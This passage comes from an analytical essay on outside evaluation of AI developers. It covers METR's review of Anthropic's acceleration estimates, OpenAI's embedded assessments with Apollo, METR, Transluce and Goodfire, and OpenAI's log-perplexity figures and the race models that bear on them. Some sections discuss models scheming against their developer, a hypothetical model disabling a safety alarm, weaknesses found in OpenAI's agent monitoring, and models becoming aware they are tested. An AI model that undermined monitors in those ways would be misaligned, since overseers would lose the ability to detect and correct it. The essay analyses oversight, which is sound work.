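Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

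His argument is reasonable for techniques. If a training method doubled Anthropic's progress, a competitor could try it within weeks, and even learning which kinds of research had worked could save it months of failed experiments. The argument is weaker for forecasts. A rival that learned when Anthropic expected its next advance might hurry, but it would not learn how to make the advance, and regulators need forecasts to prepare. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted text was about techniques. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

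A developer can also limit a report by narrowing the study. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have helped outsiders judge Anthropic's statement that safety received about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a shortage of time or data. Outsiders know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

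### The August report in two versions

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa quotes the public version as saying that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's coverage at the time (2026) agrees, and adds that Anthropic had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

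The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two.

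The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the 1.5% difference is tiny beside the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Someone who read only the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was still short of a doubling, but the private version would have led them to think it might already have reached one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

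The wording affected how outsiders would judge Anthropic's compliance with its own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This difference more likely arose because Anthropic preferred a simple statement on the safe side of its threshold than because it wanted to protect commercial secrets. Saying that a doubling was plausible would have revealed no training method, and three months later Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two. The company may not have been trying to mislead anyone, since the private report itself leaned towards a figure below two. But the public version left out the doubt that a regulator would most have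 wanted to know about.

METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before, in its May review of the February risk report (METR 2026). The report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It thought the report itself did not adequately support the conclusion. A staff survey was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report, and it published its review of the original version as well as an updated one so that readers could see what had been wrong.

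### A public verdict on private evidence

METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". How much a reader should rely on it depends on how often METR would reach the same verdict if it were wrong. Suppose that a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if there had been one. If it would also report one 20% of the time when there hadn't, its report raises the reader's confidence to

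(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 80%

If METR would make that mistake 40% of the time, confidence rises only to 67%. Someone who could read the evidence could better judge which error rate is closer to the truth. Everyone else has to judge from METR's record and incentives.

METR's record is fairly reassuring. It has contradicted Anthropic in public, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, so its criticism carries some risk. It also published the results that weaken its own headline, including the estimate of 1.4. Its incentives are harder to judge. Because METR studies catastrophic risk from AI, it may be quicker than others to see acceleration. It also depends on developers for data, which may make it slower to complain about them. It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. Rapid progress worries regulators,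 but it supported Amodei's case for an industry-wide slowdown and may have appealed to investors two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

The verdict still gives outsiders an estimate from people who saw the underlying data, with a warning about how uncertain it is and a list of subjects to ask about. Before November, the best public estimate of Anthropic's pace was the company's own, which was too low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Five days after the report appeared, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had crossed the threshold. It may have been about to say so anyway, but staying silent had become more awkward.

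Other researchers gain less, because they cannot use the missing evidence to correct their own estimates. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Finding out whether Greenblatt or METR was mistaken, and why, would require the measures of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed. The published index is not enough, because some reasonable ways of analysing it give results within Greenblatt's range.

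A government could use the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports a suggestion to subpoena Anthropic. The EU's AI Office might be able to request the report under its own powers, and would have to keep the contents confidential. Congress or the AI Office could then ask a second group of experts whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, and publish only the answer. That would take much less work than another eleven weeks inside the company.

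McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its scaling policy and what new steps it was taking on safety and security. Anthropic has since stated its position on the threshold in the prospectus, but without its detailed reasoning, which would be the most useful thing for the analysis to add.

Repeating METR's study would also help outsiders check Amodei's promise to pace the training of new models. The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November affects public releases and the start of one training run, and the company could keep improving its research tools in the meantime. If METR measured the index again in the spring, using the same method and including unreleased models, it could report whether progress inside Anthropic had slowed. METR would only need to publish the index, a single number that Anthropic has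 already allowed it to publish once.

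## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that Amodei had made for Anthropic. He tweeted on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems (quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Safety staff at a developer can usually read their colleagues' messages, ask engineers questions informally, and follow up on things they notice by chance. An outsider with the same freedom could find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

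On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could keep that promise by inviting one auditor for a week, so Altman had promised considerably more than the accord required.

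On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which he thinks the agreements fail to meet. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees with him about its own case, describing its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

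### What each assessor will do

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire builds tools for examining the inner workings of models. METR will look at reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The table draws on Transluce's post, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and press accounts of the terms.

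| Assessor | Question | Length of stay | Access | Contact with staff | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would it notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, subject to redaction |
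| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways it missed? | A pilot that starts with that run | Versions of the model from the run, its outputs and monitoring records | Not on OpenAI's list of what METR will get | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI makes available | A report Transluce controls, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
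| Goodfire | What do models' inner workings reveal about problems in training? | A pilot | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works closely with OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope was "less expansive". The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but rivals and regulators will probably learn less from it.

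OpenAI now lets assessors say more than it used to. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing and made the contracts' own terms confidential. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can now describe the conditions they work under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. Readers who know what an assessor could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow check for a general finding of safety.

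### Apollo's publication rules

Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to undermine their own safety controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into trying.
- Models have not tried during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Any of these could turn out to be false, so they meet the standard for verifiable claims that Brundage and colleagues set in 2020.

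OpenAI can restrict what Apollo sees and publishes. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information or request redactions solely because the information or finding is unfavourable.

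The ban on hiding bad news is hard to enforce, because evidence of a failure is often confidential for other reasons. Suppose Apollo finds that a model tried to disable an alarm, and the proof is a log that also shows how the alarm works. OpenAI would have a good security reason to remove the log, but it might also want to hide the failure. Readers could not tell the company's motive from a single redaction, but they would have grounds for suspicion if OpenAI removed the evidence for nine out of ten unfavourable findings and only two out of ten favourable ones. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it would be useful to include a count of this kind.

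A stricter rule applies to information based on conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI attests to it (formally states that it is true) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule prevents one engineer's mistake or gossip from being published as fact. It also makes the company responsible for a statement it could otherwise blame on a confused employee. A false attestation about catastrophic risk could violate California's SB 53.

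An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that staff switched off a safety alarm for two weeks in October. If OpenAI attests to this, readers can be almost certain it happened, because a company has little reason to admit to a failure that didn't occur. If OpenAI declines but Apollo finds the gap in the alarm's records, Apollo can publish the finding, subject to redaction. Readers then have to trust Apollo and the records, though OpenAI chose which records Apollo could see.

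If OpenAI declines and Apollo cannot confirm the story, readers learn only about the refusal. Suppose that a reader thought the story had an even chance of being true. OpenAI would always refuse to attest to a false story, and suppose it would also refuse 60% of the time if the story were true. After a refusal, the chance that staff switched off the alarm is

(0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.30 / 0.80 ≈ 38%

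The refusal has made the failure somewhat less likely, because a company will also refuse to confirm a rumour that is wrong.

Now suppose that the engineer said the alarm had never been off. A company would normally be happy to confirm this, so suppose it refuses only 10% of the time if the statement is true and 90% of the time if it is false. After a refusal, the chance that the alarm was never off is

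(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%

A reader who knows only that OpenAI declined to attest to something about its alarms can't tell which calculation applies. If Apollo asks for both kinds of attestation equally often, a refusal raises the reader's estimate of the chance of a failure only from 50% to about 58%. Apollo could make its reports of refusals far more informative by saying, if OpenAI allows it, whether the employee's statement would have supported or undermined OpenAI's claim.

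A report that mentions no refusals is also ambiguous. Apollo has the right to report refusals, but readers would need to know that it had reported all of them. Even then, there might have been none only because no employee had told Apollo anything awkward.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside researchers have investigated OpenAI on site before, but with much less time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days to examine the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident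 or hard to understand.

Three people working for six days put in 18 working days. Apollo's team of six, if they all work full time for four months, would put in about 520, or 29 times as many, so they should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves.

But the three investigators started from a known event, so they could ask what had happened and which agents had taken part. According to Mowshowitz, METR wanted to analyse more internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as its example. The first phase of its new agreement covers a single training run instead. If an assessor could examine the losses of control that California is asking about, it could tell the public how serious they were without publishing the details.

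Transluce's staff were not due to arrive until December, so the closest thing to a first result comes from a separate trial that METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and the two found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The assessors could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

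OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but neither had verified this. The trial probably made OpenAI safer, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI's claim of a fix, as they did after AISI tested GPT-5.5. An assessor who leaves after six weeks cannot check whether repairs last. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

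### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

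Under the rule on approved contacts, if an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This matters most when the employee has bad news. An engineer who thinks managers are hiding a failure would have to let the company know that she wanted to talk, and the recent dismissals of three safety researchers would give her another reason to keep quiet.

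The agreements should provide good evidence about how OpenAI's models behave, but Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. Amodei had made that check one of the main jobs of an embedded evaluator. Under the present agreement, Transluce might discover that a test for deception is weak, but it would have much more trouble discovering that managers had released a model despite a bad result on a test that worked.

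In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved group and can ask the company for statements about what they have learned informally. Evaluators also told NPR that their field has no common rules. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and Reuters has reported that AI companies fear assessors could take proprietary information to rivals.

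The lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI offered METR less than METR had proposed and less than Anthropic had given it a month earlier. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, called the agreements reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

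The terms of the next phase should show which of them is right. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce more models, deeper access to the tests, and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. That information would come closer to a check on OpenAI's conduct than anything in the first phase.

### Who pays and who chooses

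Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. An assessor that takes no money avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs the company to invite it back. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

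Goodfire has a different kind of conflict of interest. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but readers of its assessment should still know about OpenAI's interest in buying it.

Developers also control how long assessors have. SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got only four, so it reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several assessors have adopted voluntarily, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who gave up equity to speak freely, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Mikita Balesni, another of the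 dismissed researchers, says he saw assessors negotiating over small improvements to their access in his last week at OpenAI, even though Altman had promised far more.

Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law could also change who selects the assessors. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out persistent critics. Paying assessors from a government or pooled fund would not prevent this if the developer still chose them. A public body could instead assign assessors from an approved list and let the developer object to individuals, with reasons. It would need enough expertise to judge the assessors and the objections, which would be difficult for an office as thinly staffed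 as the EU's.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in development decisions. Transluce's agreement gives it one route to people with real power, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will send the committee its full, unredacted findings and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions.

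Committee member Zico Kolter testified at trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's nonprofit control. The group found this encouraging but doubts that OpenAI's nonprofit is overseeing the business as independently as it should. It also noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. Transluce's findings about an internal model could therefore delay a release without the public learning what they were.

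Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Other assessors could use this information when they negotiate their own terms.

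## OpenAI's publication of its training-progress figures

The assessors inside OpenAI will take months to report, and rivals will see only the parts that aren't redacted. On 22 November 2026, six days after announcing those agreements, OpenAI gave rivals some information directly by publishing *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It includes a measure of how well the company's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It also proposes that developers agree on limits, based on this and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better.

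Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that AI companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

### What log-perplexity measures

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in a very large body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then train further to make a product.

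Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on up to the last. Lower scores are better, and a model that was certain of every token and always right would score zero.

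Suppose that a line of code continues with three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 25%. Its score is

−⅓ × (ln 0.50 + ln 0.80 + ln 0.25) = 2.303 / 3 ≈ 0.77

The model would have got the same score by giving every correct token a probability of 46%. The third column of the table converts OpenAI's scores in the same way, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

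| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for each correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
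| The next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further advances that it can't predict |

The scores improved unevenly. Mowshowitz, who went through the chart point by point, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Scores then improved hugely between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model on the chart scores better still. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

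Pachocki prefers log-perplexity to benchmarks because models soon outgrow benchmarks. Most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-3, but any language model can try to predict the next token. Developers can also calculate log-perplexity during training, so a limit based on it could apply before anyone used the model, even inside the company.

The drawback is that nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki writes that this was not at all clear in advance for past models. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, so a limit at 0.70 would be a precaution against dangers that no one has identified yet.

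### Why the scores are hard to compare

Each developer uses a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers split the same text differently. Suppose that two companies test their models on the same 1,200 bytes of code, a byte being roughly one character. Both models give the whole passage the same probability, and the logarithms add up to −240 in each case. The first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens of about four bytes each. The second's produces 240 tokens of about five bytes. Their scores are

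240 / 300 = 0.80 for the first company
240 / 240 = 1.00 for the second

On OpenAI's scale this is the difference between its recent models and GPT-3.5, yet the two models predict equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that companies might need to report bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text and not by the number of tokens. Both models in the example would score

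240 / (1,200 × ln 2) ≈ 0.29 bits per byte

The choice of unit would matter even more under a shared limit, because companies would gain from making their models look less capable. If developers agreed not to go below 0.80 per token, the first company could use longer tokens for its next model, report a score of 1.00 and keep training.

OpenAI's own series may contain a smaller error of this kind. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. In that case, OpenAI made more progress during the flat years than its chart suggests. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes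 that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

The test data, a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code held out from training, cause a separate problem. Code is full of easily predicted brackets and repeated names, so a score on code cannot be compared with a score on newspaper articles. A company that trains on more code will also do better on such a test without necessarily being ahead in anything else. And if later models were trained on newer OpenAI code that reuses parts of the snapshot, their scores would improve for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

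The measure's most serious limitation is that it covers only pretraining. Reasoning step by step before answering makes models much more capable but does not improve their log-perplexity. GPT-5.2 could do far more than GPT-4 with nearly the same score. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay just above GPT-4's score and used no other measure, the limit would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until the end of 2025. Any serious limit would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions but does not specify.

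PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers have warned that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can score well by being very confident about the easy tokens while getting an important one wrong, such as the word in a computer program that decides whether to allow or block a user.

Pachocki lists several of these weaknesses himself. Mint's *Explained* reports another from his list, which is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 0.08 of an avoidable error of 0.39, or about 21%. A further improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would be the same size on the chart but would remove half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, that further improvement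 would remove only 17%. Negotiators choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would therefore not know what share of the avoidable error separated the two.

### A test run by someone else

Microsoft has published a score that can be compared directly with OpenAI's, because it used the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Suleyman called this access a special case. Anthropic and Google are unlikely to accept a test made from a competitor's code, and OpenAI is unlikely to hand them the code. A third party would have to run a shared test, and it would need:

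- new text from several fields that no developer has trained on, in large enough amounts that luck has little effect on the scores
- a score in bits per byte, calculated with the same amount of preceding text for every model
- access to base models, including unreleased ones, and to the exact probabilities they assign
- separate tests of the finished models, to catch what developers add after pretraining.

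If the test runs on the developer's computers, the developer may see the text and train its next model on it. If it runs on the tester's computers, the tester has to hold the model's weights, which developers guard closely. The tester could avoid the first problem by using each text once and then publishing it, which would also let other researchers check the test's quality.

The tester would also have to check that the developer had submitted the right model. A developer close to the limit could submit last year's model, or one it had deliberately made worse. An assessor already working inside the company would be more likely to notice this than one who was only sent the model.

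Companies can publish useful figures before there is a common test. Mowshowitz argues that the change in scores between models of the same family matters most at first. If Anthropic published its own series, with its own tokenizer and test data, outsiders could see whether its progress had sped up, which METR spent eleven weeks trying to establish. They still could not tell whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

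### Races in which everyone knows the score

If such a test existed and every developer knew how close its rivals were, the race would be less safe, according to an early model of AI competition. This is surprising, because companies would no longer cut corners out of fear of an imaginary competitor.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms everyone.

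A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* represents how much capability matters. If *µ* is high, teams gain little by skimping on safety.

Two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows even its own capability. A team could raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point by cutting its safety by one point. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now face an extra one-point risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

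Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability *x* does best with a safety level of *x*/2, because a weak team has to take more risk to have any hope of winning. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. For example, if the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.3, then with full enmity the rival would give up all its precautions to win, and score 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.75, and the risk would have been 25%. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution. The average risk over all possible pairs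 of teams is 5/12, or about 42%.

The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other races between two teams:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between the teams makes the race safer, whatever they know. In the model, ignorance is always safest, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row.

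Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that complete ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. OpenAI's chart shows that a developer now measures its own progress constantly. Developers can't return to the first column, so the choice is between the second and the third.

### When openness makes a race safer

The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption, because research involves luck. In their version, each state still chooses between safety and speed, but its chance of winning is

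P(1 wins) = e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and e is here the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the model behaves like the earlier one.

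With this change, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, because the leader feels secure and the laggard sees little point in taking risks, while states that learn they are close together cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in a highly decisive race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the first effect with the atomic bomb. American fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model on GovAI's website, likewise finds that a weak laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

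In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter. The more the loser affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. This seems closer to AI in 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a company's test systems and could do harm without their developer winning any race.

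It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in the AI race is. Several companies have models of similar quality, and a small lead in pretraining has not let any of them shut out the others, which favours openness. But Pachocki fears that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If a company slightly ahead in automated research could greatly extend its lead, small leads would become more decisive, and news that a rival was close would become more dangerous. So developers probably have more to gain from agreeing on limits while small leads still matter fairly little.

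The models also leave out the main reason OpenAI gives for publishing, because the teams in them cannot make agreements and only respond to each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues note that reducing enmity could allow teams to agree on more safety than they would choose separately, and that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach. The figures could make everyone safer even in a close race if they led to an enforceable limit, but if no agreement follows, developers will have received the dangerous information without that benefit.

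In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, who helped build the 2013 model, wrote that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good. But he thought openness about source code, science, and possibly capabilities could tighten the competition around the time of the first advanced AI. A developer might then lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

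By Bostrom's classification, OpenAI's chart is mainly openness about capability, the kind he was least sure of. It also reveals a little science. The post contains no training methods, but it indicates to competitors that pretraining has begun to produce large gains again after a long period of small ones. That would help a rival decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on a bigger base model or on better reasoning.

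### What the disclosure cost and what it proved

Outsiders disagree about how much OpenAI gave up by publishing the figures. Mowshowitz thanked the company for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Nathan Calvin, in the same collection of replies, argued that if OpenAI was willing to publish such figures, they could not be very commercially sensitive. Both may be right, since publishing could have harmed OpenAI only slightly. OpenAI may also have benefited, because a chart that shows rapid recent progress and an even better model on the way is attractive to investors and potential employees. A less careful developer might therefore have published it too.

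The chart is evidence of capability and past progress, although OpenAI ran the test itself, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI intends to do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki gave one example of a milestone, a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS reports that he did not set a first limit or a date.

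The proposal would have been a costly signal if OpenAI had promised to stop at some score by itself. For example, it could have promised not to use any model scoring below 0.70, even internally, until outside assessors had approved a new monitoring method, and to keep to this for six months whether or not others joined. Pachocki asks developers in general to commit, so OpenAI has risked little so far. If no one else agrees, it can continue as before and say that it tried.

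There is still some reason to take the proposal seriously. A shared limit usually hurts the leader most, because the leader reaches it first and then has to wait while others catch up. If OpenAI believes it is ahead in pretraining, it has proposed a limit that could erase its lead. But a limit that ignored gains made after pretraining would hurt OpenAI less, and OpenAI has been good at making those gains.

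Pachocki also argued for restraint. He expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable as models improve, and models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would probably not say that its own checks will become less reliable. Pachocki thinks AI will probably help with safety research, but not fast enough to keep up with the potential acceleration in pretraining. Free Press Journal reports that he wants developers to agree on how to test more capable models, and how to challenge the arguments for their safety, before using them.

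### The replies

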